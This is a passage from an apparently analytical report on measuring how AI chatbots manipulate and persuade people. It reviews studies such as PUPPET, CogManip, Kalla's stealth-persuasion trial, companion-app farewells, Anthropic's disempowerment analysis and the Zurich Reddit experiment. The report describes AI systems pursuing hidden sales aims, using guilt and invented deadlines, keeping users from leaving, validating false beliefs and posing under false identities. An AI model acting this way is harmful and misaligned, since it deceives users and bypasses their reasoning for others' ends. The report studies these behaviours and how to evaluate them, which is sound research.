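A more serious problem is that the benchmark compares results, although its appeal comes from a fair process. A model could guilt-trip people into supporting exactly the proposals that a poll's participants came to support after careful discussion, and still score well. The comparison also uses averages for each proposal, so it can't show whether any one person had good reason to change her mind.

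A tester could apply the same method to the two funds by giving a panel of ordinary investors all ten findings, letting them question two advisers, one favouring each fund, and recording their estimates before and after. If the panel stayed near 40% while the assistant's users went to 80%, the users would have moved about 40 points further than the full record supports. The tester would still have to read the transcripts to find out whether omissions, false claims or pressure had produced the gap.

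## Whether tactics in the text predict changed minds

An experiment that measures changes in belief needs hundreds of participants, an ethics review and a debrief, and researchers have to repeat it for each new model. An LLM judge can label as many transcripts without participants. If conversations with more manipulative tactics reliably changed minds more, the investment company could check its assistant's transcripts and skip the experiment. Shen and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues studied real people and found a weak or mixed relationship. Yue and colleagues found a very strong one using a simulated listener.

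### The PUPPET experiment

Shen and colleagues released their study in March 2026 and later revised it. They based it on PUPPET, their taxonomy of manipulation, which includes 17 tactics. Each of the 1,035 participants from the United States and Britain chose an everyday question about education or work, money, digital privacy, health or relationships, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Before and after the conversation, they rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they believed a statement related to the assistant's possible aim, such as the claim that AI can provide emotional support.

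In four of the six conditions, the assistant had a hidden aim, either harmful (such as steering people towards sponsored products) or prosocial (such as pointing out cheaper ones). In half of the six conditions, it had the participant's profile, including personality, values and life goals.

| Hidden aim | Assistant had the profile | Average shift towards the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Yes | +10.4 |
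| Harmful | No | +9.7 |
| Prosocial | Yes | −0.4 |
| Prosocial | No | −2.8 |
| None (neutral assistant) | Yes in one group, no in the other | +1.4 for both groups together |

Having the profile made no significant difference. Whether the aim was harmful or prosocial made a large difference, although the instructions were otherwise identical. On each turn the software drew three tactics at random, and the model could use one of them or none. Shen and colleagues think people already agreed with many of the prosocial statements, so they couldn't shift much further toward them. If so, the same tactics can produce a ten-point shift or none, depending on how much the listener already agrees.

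The paper also gives an overall average of 5.8 points for the four groups with a hidden aim. That doesn't match the groups' separate averages, which imply about 4.2 if the groups were similar in size, as the published test statistics suggest. At 4.2, the difference from the neutral assistant would be only borderline significant.

### Earlier detectors against the size of the shift

GPT-4o then scored every conversation using methods from earlier research. Two scores came from the benchmark by Liu and colleagues. Others came from AI-LieDar, a study of lying by AI agents; CLAIM, which detects manipulation in courtroom dialogue; and MentalManip, which detects it in film dialogue. Shen and colleagues compared each score with how far people's beliefs moved in either direction.

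| Score | Correlation with the size of the belief shift |
|---|---|
| Overall persuasiveness (Liu and colleagues) | 0.137 |
| Any unethical strategy (Liu and colleagues) | −0.023 |
| Truthfulness | 0.004 |
| Authenticity | −0.049 |
| Fairness | 0.018 |
| Average of truthfulness, authenticity and fairness | −0.021 |
| AI-LieDar | 0.007 |
| CLAIM | 0.039 |
| MentalManip | −0.022 |

Only the persuasiveness score had a statistically significant correlation, and it accounts for about 2% of the variation. It is also the score with the least to do with manipulation, since an honest argument can be persuasive. The results for the other scores are still informative. With 1,035 conversations, the margin of error is about 0.06 either way, so true correlations much above 0.1 are unlikely.

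However, this was a hard test to pass. By the paper's estimate, a hidden aim moved people by only a fifth of a standard deviation, so even a detector that perfectly identified which conversations had one would have a correlation of about 0.09 with shifts towards the aim. Predicting the size of the shift is also odd, because someone who moves 20 points away from a sales pitch counts the same as someone who moves 20 points towards it. When Shen and colleagues took direction into account, the correlation for persuasiveness was 0.095.

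### Asking a model to predict the shift

They also tried a more direct method, in which four models read the statement, the participant's first rating and the whole conversation, then predicted the second rating.

| Model | Correlation with the actual shift | Typical error (root mean square) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 20.0 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 21.9 | 16.6 |
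| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 21.3 | 15.6 |

The root mean square gives extra weight to large misses. Adding the participant's profile helped DeepSeek a little and the others hardly at all.

These correlations are much higher than the detectors', but only GPT-4o's predictions had a clearly smaller average error than simply predicting that nobody would change their mind. That prediction would be off by 15.7 points on average, because participants moved that far on average, in one direction or the other.

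The correlations may also come largely from the first rating, because extreme ratings usually drift back towards the middle, and a model can predict this without reading the conversation. Suppose that ratings before and after both average 50, with a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.6 between them. The shifts would then have a standard deviation of 22.4, the same as in PUPPET. A formula that predicted everyone would move 40% of the way back to 50 would reach a correlation of 0.45 and a typical error of 20, almost exactly GPT-4o's result. If the shifts were as large as before but the ratings had a standard deviation of 20, the best formula of this kind would reach a correlation of 0.56. With a standard deviation of 30, it would reach 0.37.

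Shen and colleagues conclude that the conversation carries meaningful information about belief change. That may be true, but their comparison includes no predictor that uses only the first rating, so it can't show how much the conversation adds to the prediction.

#### What a correlation of 0.4 means for one conversation

Even taken at face value, a correlation of 0.4 is of little use for judging a single case. The predictions account for only 16% of the variance in belief shifts (0.4 squared). The shifts have a standard deviation of about 22 points, and knowing the prediction reduces it only to about 20.

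If such a predictor estimated from the investment user's conversation that she moved 20 points towards the risky fund, her real shift would probably lie between 20 points away from the fund and 60 points towards it. Given two conversations, the predictor would correctly pick the one with the larger shift towards the aim about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. At a correlation of 0.137, it would be right 54% of the time. These figures assume a bell-shaped distribution, which PUPPET's shifts fit only roughly.

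Predictions could be more useful for comparing two versions of an assistant over thousands of conversations, because random errors mostly cancel out, though systematic errors would remain. GPT-4o underestimated shifts by 1.3 points on average, while Llama overestimated them by 2.8 and was less accurate when the aim was harmful. (The paper's abstract describes the models as underestimating shifts in general, but the detailed results show this clearly only for GPT-4o.) An error of two or three points is large compared with the effect of a hidden aim, which is only about four points.

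### Google DeepMind's tactics one at a time

A detector that reports only whether any tactic is present could miss differences between tactics, so Akbulut and colleagues compared individual tactics with what people believed and did after the policy conversations. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning other people and sowing doubt about someone's environment, such as the news media, were associated with more.

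These correlations are only suggestive. Eight tactics and four outcomes allow up to 32 comparisons, although the team left out tactics with too few observations. If none of the 32 relationships were real, one or two would probably still pass the usual 5% threshold. The team adjusted its other comparisons for this problem but not these. It also corrected an error in how it filtered the data, so correlations quoted from the earlier version of the paper may be wrong.

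The random assignment in the same experiments is better evidence. The model used tactics more than three times as often in policy replies when told to, but this did not significantly change any of the four policy outcomes. The experiments could have missed a small effect.

### CogManip's correlation of −0.89

Yue and colleagues report a far stronger relationship. In CogManip, GPT-4o played the user, judged the dialogue, and scored the user's resistance from 0 (complete surrender) to 1 (full independence). Total manipulation and resistance correlated at −0.89, so a manipulation score seems almost able to replace a measure of manipulation's effect.

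One reason not to compare CogManip's correlation of −0.89 with PUPPET's result is that it was calculated from averages. It comes from 65 data points, one for each of 13 models in each of five kinds of scenario, and each point is the average of 200 dialogues. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual dialogues, which are the differences a tester needs to predict. Suppose that a tenth of the variation in both scores lies between the 65 groups, where the scores have a perfect negative correlation, and the rest is unrelated variation between dialogues within each group. The correlation across single dialogues would be −0.10, but after averaging it would be −0.96. CogManip's models differed a lot, so the share between groups is probably more than a tenth, but the correlation across single dialogues could still be much weaker than −0.89.

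The simulated user also had instructions to be persuadable. Its prompt gave it a 30% to 60% chance of wavering whenever the assistant targeted one of its weaknesses, and the assistant's prompt listed those weaknesses. These instructions therefore created part of the relationship between manipulation and surrender.

The judging made the two scores still more alike. GPT-4o produced both in a single response, and its scoring guide defined manipulation partly by the effect on the user. A strategy scored 1 to 3 if it had limited impact, and 9 or 10 if it left the user with no autonomy. A dialogue in which the user gave in would therefore tend to get a high manipulation score and a low resistance score almost by definition. A fairer method would have one judge score the assistant's messages without seeing the replies, and would measure resistance separately, using the user's own ratings.

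Results for individual strategies suggest that it matters whether listeners are simulated or real. In CogManip, which used simulated listeners, emotional blackmail had the strongest correlation with lost resistance (−0.81). This category includes threatening catastrophe to amplify fear. In Google DeepMind's data from real people, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. The definitions differ, but a company that set its priorities from CogManip could focus on tactics that people resist.

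Simulated listeners can change the speaker's behaviour too. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the human participants with a language model, the share of replies containing a tactic rose from 30.3% to 64.5% if the speaker had been instructed to use tactics, and from 8.8% to 22.3% if it had not. They attribute the increases to differences in how real and simulated participants converse.

### Why tactics and belief shifts come apart

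Some tactics may backfire. If a detector flags equal numbers of conversations with a tactic that adds five points and a tactic that removes five, the average effect across flagged conversations will be zero. People may also resist tactics that they notice. In the pilot interviews for *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, participants often recognised the manipulative intent of an early version of the chatbot without help, so the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment.

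Unreliable labels are another likely cause. When two trained people labelled 98 of PUPPET's turns, they chose the same tactic only 55% of the time. Random measurement error pulls a correlation towards zero. But if half of the variation in the labels and half of the variation in the belief shifts were random error, a true correlation of 0.5 would shrink to 0.25, not to 0.04. Unreliable labels could therefore hide a weak relationship in PUPPET, but probably not a strong one.

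Reverse causation could hide a stronger one. A model may press harder on people who aren't giving way, just as doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients. Suppose the investment assistant talks to 100 users who are open to persuasion and 100 who are resistant. Without tactics the open users would move 20 points and the resistant ones would not move. Tactics add five points for everyone, but the assistant uses them mostly on resistant users:

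| | With tactics | Average shift | Without tactics | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open users | 20 | 25 | 80 | 20 |
| Resistant users | 80 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| All users | 100 | 9 | 100 | 16 |

The tactics worked on every user, but users who encountered them changed their views by seven points less than those who didn't. Google DeepMind's result for fear and guilt could also reflect who received the appeals, if its model used them only on stubborn participants.

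PUPPET's design offers a way to check this, because on each turn the software offered the model one of eight emotional tactics, such as guilt, chosen at random. Researchers could compare users' belief shifts according to how often the software offered guilt in their first five turns, whether or not the model used it. A user's stubbornness can't affect a random draw, so any difference would be due to the offers. The comparison would understate the effect of guilt itself, because the model could decline to use it.

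Finally, the conversations may vary too little for a detector to predict changed minds. Two thirds of PUPPET's conversations had instructions to manipulate. A detector that flags 95 of 100 conversations can't separate the ones that changed minds from the ones that didn't. Even if the flagged conversations moved people one standard deviation further than the other five, the correlation between being flagged and moving people would be only about 0.2. People also moved little, by a median of two points with a hidden aim and zero without one.

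### Whether detectors are useless

Shen and colleagues conclude that existing detectors classify language but do not predict behaviour, and that safety work should move from detecting tactics towards auditing effects on belief. They also say that detecting deception or unethical persuasion is valuable in its own right.

Counting tactics is no substitute for an experiment, so a low rate of tactics would not prove that an investment company's assistant doesn't sway customers. But process harm does not depend on success. A bank would not excuse an adviser for inventing deadlines just because his clients rarely believed them. Suppose the assistant invents a midnight deadline and the user ignores it. Her estimate stays at 40%, so an audit of beliefs would find no change, even though the assistant tried to bypass her reasoning.

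Labels may also help the person in the conversation, even if they can't predict how much her beliefs would change. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, disclosures that included PUPPET's tactic labels sharply reduced belief shift, but they also revealed the chatbot's aim, and the experiment couldn't separate the two effects. The pilot interviews suggest that the labels' format matters. Participants read the short tags under each message but rarely used a side panel that kept a running count of tactics. A detector's usual output is closer to the running count.

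A weakness of the argument from process harm is that labeling a tactic manipulative still requires some evidence about its effects. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition requires manipulation to be *likely* to degrade someone's decision-making, so if a tactic never impaired anyone's reasoning, the label would only identify a style of writing. But belief shift is a poor measure of these effects. A frightened user might stop checking the fees and still give the same estimate, and a guilt-tripped user might buy a fund she doesn't believe in.

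Researchers could test the labels more fairly by assigning a single tactic at random and measuring how well people reason afterwards. They could give investors a choice of funds in which one is better whatever the market does, ask them to list each fund's drawbacks, and record whether they looked at the fees. If an invented deadline made investors check less and choose worse, that would justify counting it as process harm, even if their average confidence in the fund had not changed.

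## Checking results against ordinary use

Most of the experiments described so far set the topic and rough length of people's conversations. The first study in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) is typical. Researchers recruited people through the survey site Prolific and randomly assigned them to discuss immigration or the minimum wage. Those who got a chatbot moved on automatically after 500 seconds, then immediately gave their views on the policy.

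At home, people choose the subject themselves and can close the window when they get bored. They hear from friends, newspapers and other chatbots before they act, and they may return to the same chatbot for weeks. The other sources probably weaken a chatbot's influence, but weeks of useful answers could build a trust that eight minutes can't. The investment user might mention the risky fund to her sister, who talks her out of it, or she might ask the assistant about it a dozen times and discuss it with nobody else.

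### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

The best evidence on this so far is a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot that stealthily argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

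Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. One openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into such a conversation.

The stealth effect may well be zero. If the three groups were about the same size, the margin of error for comparing any two would be roughly 0.09 standard deviations either way, or less if the analysis adjusted for people's earlier views. But the same margin makes a stealth effect above about 0.12 standard deviations unlikely, and even 0.12 would be only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

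### Why the gap doesn't measure secrecy

It would be easy to conclude that hidden persuasion is a tenth as powerful as open persuasion. The experiment doesn't show this, because the two groups also differed in how much argument they heard. The stealth chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, and plenty of people can use a chatbot for eight weeks without mentioning economic policy. Very different situations would produce the same average:

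| Share of users who heard any argument | Average effect on those users | Average over the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.068 | 0.034 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.034 |

In the last row, a hidden argument works almost as well as an open conversation but reaches few people. The difference hardly matters to someone worried about an election, because the average effect over all users is what counts there. It matters a lot for the investment assistant, because everyone who opens it wants to talk about investing.

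The arguments were probably more direct in the open conversation too. A chatbot that adds a point about the minimum wage to an answer about a household budget can't say much about the policy without making the persuasion obvious. In an open conversation, it can spend every message on the policy and answer each objection. The open conversation also came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade.

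Experiments that change only what people know about a conversation, while keeping the conversation much the same, suggest that secrecy wasn't why the stealth chatbot was weak. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the chatbot was more persuasive when its aim was hidden. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories, found no clear difference. People who had been warned that the AI would try to persuade them lowered their belief by 9.1 points, about 1.8 points less than people in the standard version, but the uncertainty around that difference ranges from a 6-point loss in persuasion to a small gain. Instructing the AI to avoid evidence and reasoned counterargument was the only change that clearly made it less persuasive.

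If openness tends to reduce persuasion or leave it unchanged, it can't easily explain why Kalla's open conversation was ten times as persuasive. The amount and directness of the argument are more likely reasons. To isolate the effect of secrecy, an experimenter could add a group whose chatbot also argues only when the subject comes up, but with its side always shown on the screen.

### Goodbyes in companion apps

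Another way to study ordinary use is to examine apps that people already have on their phones. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues, examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. The 37.4% average given earlier covers five apps with very different rates: 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai.

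GPT-4o sent the 1,200 farewells that the abstract describes as real; only the apps' replies were real. Playing the user, it exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, 200 times for each of six apps. Two of the authors developed the six categories of tactic from the apps' replies and then labelled the same replies, which probably helped the two agree so closely.

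The researchers also checked records of real conversations and found that people said goodbye in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, the wellness app that used no manipulative tactics. If users of the other five apps say goodbye about as often, between 4% and 9% of their conversations would include a manipulative farewell. Heavy users would see more of them, because people say goodbye more often in long conversations.

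The researchers also ran an experiment to test whether the tactics keep people in the app, which an audit like this can't show. In it, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, then sent a goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
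| Wishes the user a peaceful day (control) | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Wants to say one more thing first | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the plain goodbye did. Enjoyment ratings did not explain the extra time or messages. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger led people to send more messages after each of the five manipulative replies. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. In about three quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, and many people were polite even when Jessie was not. A company that looked only at its usage figures could easily mistake the extra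 use for satisfaction.

However, the participants had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes. Guilt explained none of the effect, but someone who has confided in a companion every night for a year might feel a lot of guilt. The experiment also measured the effect in minutes and messages. An extra minute and a half matters little to most people, and nobody asked users of the real apps weeks later whether they minded.

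### Labelling real conversations

Companies that run chatbots can study what real users say on a much larger scale than experiments allow. In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "situational disempowerment", in which a person holds inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their values.

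Disempowerment is broader than manipulation because it requires neither a tactic nor a hidden goal. It could include a user who has Claude write every message to her boyfriend and sends them unread. Since a person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, the team mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They also looked for signs that it had actually happened, such as a user returning to say they regretted sending a message.

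Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

| What the classifier found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
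| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |

The rates varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone asking for advice about a marriage.

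Sharma and colleagues consider their figures for actual disempowerment a lower bound, because many people who regret following advice never go back and tell the chatbot. That is plausible, and the screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. But with rates this low, even a small false-positive rate could make the figures too high. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 3,000 as severe, about 500 of those 1,140 would be mistakes.

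The published check doesn't rule this out. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

The larger problem is that there is no control group. In some of the worst conversations, Claude told people who believed they were under surveillance that they were right. Those people may have been just as convinced before talking to Claude, and they might have found agreement elsewhere. Vulnerable users had higher rates of disempowerment, but this doesn't show whether Claude harmed them or whether people already in trouble ask more dangerous questions.

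User ratings don't resolve this question either. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got more thumbs-up than average. People may like being agreed with or be content to let a chatbot decide for them. A rating given at the time also can't show what someone thinks later, such as after a relationship has ended or money has been lost.

The conversations suggest that laboratory studies have concentrated on one kind of influence, moving people towards a position the researchers chose. In these conversations, Claude most often distorted people's views by agreeing too warmly with what they already thought, often at their request. A test that looked only for movement towards a hidden goal would not detect this.

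### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich got closer to ordinary life than most experimenters by not telling people they were being studied. For several months they used AI to write comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit community with 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue with it. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, the AI posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers also used another language model to infer users' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts, to personalize the replies.

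The community's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and called it psychological manipulation. Their rules ban bots and require people to disclose AI-written comments. The researchers replied that an ethics committee had approved the work and that its benefits substantially outweighed its risks. They described it as a controlled, low-risk study of something anybody could already do, including people trying to rig an election or stir up hatred.

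The moderators answered that OpenAI had used material from the same community without experimenting on people without their consent. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer said the company was preparing formal legal demands. A university spokesperson said the ethics committee had advised the researchers to comply fully with the platform's rules, though its advice was not binding. The committee planned stricter reviews, and the researchers decided not to publish.

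People who know they are in a study may argue less or try to please the experimenter. The Reddit users didn't know, so the researchers had a point about realism. But the setting was less ordinary than it seems, because everyone who posts there has asked to be argued with. The false identities also make it hard to tell how much of the persuasion came from the arguments themselves. If someone changes his mind about sexual violence after hearing from a survivor, he is treating her experience as evidence, and in this study the experience was invented. The users were deceived, and because the researchers withdrew their findings, other scientists got almost nothing to check.

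Researchers can get some of that realism by studying users who consent. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026), a Princeton team had 160 ChatGPT users ask the same election questions in their own accounts just before the November 2026 US midterms, twice with the chatbot's memory of them on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies rated each answer for political slant. This design shows what a chatbot tells users whose details it remembers, but not whether they believe it.

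A company or regulator could go further by removing an influence already in place. If the investment assistant already had its secret instruction, the company could delete it for a random half of customers, then compare what the two halves bought and how satisfied they were a year later. This would be a proper experiment on real savings, and it would leave no customer worse off than before it began. The company would still owe the customers whose assistant kept the instruction an explanation and probably compensation.

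### Whether laboratory effects overstate real influence

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), an essay published a week before Kalla's results, Karthik Tadepalli accepts that AI is more persuasive than expert humans in experiments but denies that this has carried over to the real world. He argues that its effects should be visible by now because every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology.

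One explanation is that persuading someone is easier than getting her attention. Simon (2026) points out in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that experimenters pay people to talk to a chatbot, which campaigns mostly can't do. He cites an estimate that, once the cost of reaching people is included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is real, but much smaller than one might expect from a machine that can hold thousands of conversations at once.

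Figures from one campaign firm suggest that few texts lead to a conversation, and fewer still change a mind. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political says the firm sent over 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations with voters, or about one for every 86 texts. Even if each conversation had the full 21-point effect of Kalla's open conversation, the firm would have changed about 7,350 minds, or about one for every 400 texts. The real number is probably lower, since people who reply to a campaign may already support it.

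The midterms are weaker evidence. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* the elections reports that sponsors, mostly Republican, spent over $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements and that the Democrats won easily. But advertisements differ from conversations, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Some foreign operations may also not have come to light, as one expert quoted there warns, and covert influence that works well is the kind observers would miss.

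Laboratory results are still useful evidence about ordinary use, partly because the effects can last. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. The argument about attention also applies mainly to persuaders who have to find an audience. A company whose customers come to it for advice already has their attention. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a chatbot that people were using to choose a book nearly tripled how often they chose sponsored titles. So laboratory effects probably overstate how much a general chatbot changes political opinion, but they may be about right for an assistant that someone consults about the product it is selling.

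The other reply is that an average can hide serious harm to a few people. Kowal and colleagues argue that testing can leave out vulnerable audiences, and that even a low success rate matters on the most dangerous subjects. Kalla's average of 0.034 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved a tiny amount, or that 2% of people moved by 1.7 standard deviations, a very large change, and the rest not at all.

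Comparing the spread of opinions would barely help to distinguish these cases. If 2% of people moved that far, the spread in the stealth group would grow by only about 3%, about as much as the spreads of two groups of a thousand people typically differ by chance. Experimenters would do better to identify beforehand the people most likely to be susceptible, and recruit enough of them to compare separately.

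This reply shows only that a small average is compatible with serious harm. The Claude conversations are some evidence that such harm happens, because a few users described acting on false beliefs or regretting what they had sent, but there was no control group. A chatbot company could supply one by randomly giving some consenting users a version that agrees with them less readily, then asking everyone in the study a few months later how things had turned out. The study would have to be very large, because few people are at risk, and it would have to follow up those who stopped using the chatbot, because they may include the people it harmed most.

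## Reaching a judgement about one attempt

Suppose the investment user learns about the secret instruction and asks the company whether its assistant manipulated her. The company has run a careful experiment and can tell her how the assistant affects customers on average. It can't work out from that average how the assistant affected her, and a larger experiment of the same kind wouldn't help.

### From a group to one person

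In the experiment, some customers had a manipulative version of the conversation. Others heard an open argument, in which the assistant stated its goal and made an honest case for the risky fund. After the manipulative version, 30% changed their minds in the fund's favour, compared with 20% after the open argument. The user had the manipulative version and changed her mind. She wants to know how likely it is that the open argument would not have changed it.

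Each customer would respond to the two versions in one of four ways, but she hears only one version, so nobody can observe which way is hers. Two very different sets of 100 customers would produce the same results:

| How customers would respond | Manipulation never puts anyone off | Nobody responds to both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Change after either version | 20 | 0 |
| Change only after the manipulative version | 10 | 30 |
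| Change only after the open argument | 0 | 20 |
| Change after neither | 70 | 50 |
| Total who change after the manipulative version | 30 | 30 |
| Total who change after the open argument | 20 | 20 |

If manipulation never puts anyone off, 10 of the 30 customers who changed their minds after the manipulative version needed it, and the probability for the user is one third. If nobody responds to both versions, all 30 needed it, and the probability is one.

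It can't be lower than a third. Each total includes the people who would change after either version, so subtracting one total from the other removes them:

share moved only by manipulation = 30% − 20% + share moved only by the open argument

The last share can't be negative, so at least 10% of customers needed the manipulative version, which is a third of the 30%. The probability is exactly a third only if the last share is zero, meaning that the manipulative version never stops anyone from changing her mind. If *m* is the share who change after the manipulative version and *o* is the share who change after the open argument, the general limits are:

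(*m* − *o*) ÷ *m* ≤ probability ≤ (1 − *o*) ÷ *m*

A lower limit below 0 counts as 0, and an upper limit above 1 counts as 1. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this quantity the probability of necessity.

The probability of a third assumes that manipulation never puts anyone off, which is doubtful. A careful investor might have bought the fund after an honest comparison but refused when given an invented deadline. If 5% of customers are like that, then 15% would buy only after the manipulative version, and the probability rises to a half.

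A second experiment would only measure the 30% and the 20% more precisely. With sampling error, the lower limit would fall between about 17% and 47% with 500 customers in each group, and between about 32% and 35% with 50,000. The upper limit would still be 100%, because both sets of customers in the table would produce the same results however many people took part. Giving everyone both versions wouldn't help either, since a customer who has already heard the pitch may respond differently to the honest case.

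Knowing more about the user can help. Suppose half of the customers had never invested before, and the company compared them with the rest:

| Customers | Changed after the manipulative version | Changed after the open argument | Probability that someone who changed needed the manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New investors | 50% | 10% | 80% to 100% |
| Experienced investors | 10% | 30% | 0% to 100% |
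| Everyone, ignoring experience | 30% | 20% | 33% to 100% |

The user was asking whether to start investing, so the first row applies to her. But even the 80% describes new investors in general, and she may differ from them in ways nobody recorded.

Civil courts in England and the United States usually decide whether a claim is more likely true than not. Without further assumptions, group results can meet that standard only if the manipulative version changes more than twice as many minds as the open argument.

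The probability also covers only part of her complaint. Even if an honest case would have convinced her, the invented deadline was still an attempt to bypass her reasoning. An investigator needs evidence from her own conversation to judge that attempt.

### Combining the evidence

An investigator who has the transcript, the assistant's instructions and the user's cooperation could proceed as follows:

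1. Ask someone who hasn't seen the transcript to list the facts that a reasonable buyer would want to know about both funds.
2. Read the transcript, mark any manipulative tactics and check each factual claim. People should reread whatever an LLM judge flagged, because many flags are false when tactics are rare.
3. Compare the transcript with the list of facts and note what the assistant left out.
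4. Find out what goal the company gave the assistant and what its training rewarded. Rerun the conversation many times with the instruction, without it, and with the sale already certain.
5. Ask the user what she thought the assistant was trying to do and who would gain from it.
6. Tell her about the instruction and the missing facts. Then ask what she now thinks of the fund and, separately, whether she minds how the assistant persuaded her.

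The fifth step has to come before the sixth, because hindsight could change her answer.

The reruns are the most valuable part, because an investigator can replay the assistant but not the user. Suppose the assistant leaves out all five unfavourable findings in 90% of reruns with the secret instruction and in 5% without it. The formula for the user's probability also applies here, so at least (90 − 5) ÷ 90, or 94%, of such omissions would not have happened without the instruction. The investigator can therefore reach a much firmer verdict on what the assistant did than on whether it changed her decision. Reruns require the company to keep the exact model and the full conversation, including anything the assistant remembered about her from earlier chats.

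The investigator shouldn't add the findings up into a score, because three tactics don't cancel out a disclosed goal and some findings change how others should be interpreted. For example, an omission looks innocent if the assistant had no access to the missing fact, but much worse if it had the fact and mentioned the same kind of fact about the other fund.

Whether she accepts the influence is the weakest of the five kinds of evidence, because the pitch may have shaped her answer. If her estimate returns to 40% when she hears the missing findings, those findings mattered to her. But her response is more useful for deciding what the company owes her than for deciding what it did.

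### Three cases that divide the accounts

The definitions of manipulation lead to different verdicts on the same evidence. On an intent-based account, the verdict depends on whether the assistant chose its words for their effect without regard to whether they gave her good reasons. On a covertness-based account, it depends on whether the influence was hidden from her. On a reason-based account, it depends on whether the influence bypassed or weakened her reasoning, including by withholding facts.

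All three would condemn an assistant that had a secret instruction and deliberately left out the five unfavourable findings, even though its transcript contains no tactic to label. They disagree about these cases:

| | Secret sponsor, fair comparison | Open guilt trip | Copied deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics in the text | None | Daily appeals to guilt | An invented deadline |
| Goal and incentive | Secret instruction to sell; in reruns, it switches to pressure with users who respond to pressure | Disclosed instruction to sell; the messages stop once she buys | No reason to sell; it mentions the deadline for either fund, even after a purchase |
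| What she knew | Nothing about the instruction | The goal and the method | Not that the deadline was false |
| What it left out | No important fact about the funds | No important fact about the funds | That there was no deadline |
| Once told | She keeps the fund and doesn't mind | She already knew, and resents it | She wishes she had taken longer |
| Intent-based verdict | Manipulation | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
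| Covertness-based verdict | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation |
| Reason-based verdict | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |

Actual definitions often combine these conditions. Under Susser and colleagues' full definition, for example, the copied deadline would not count as manipulation, even though its influence was hidden, because the assistant didn't intend it.

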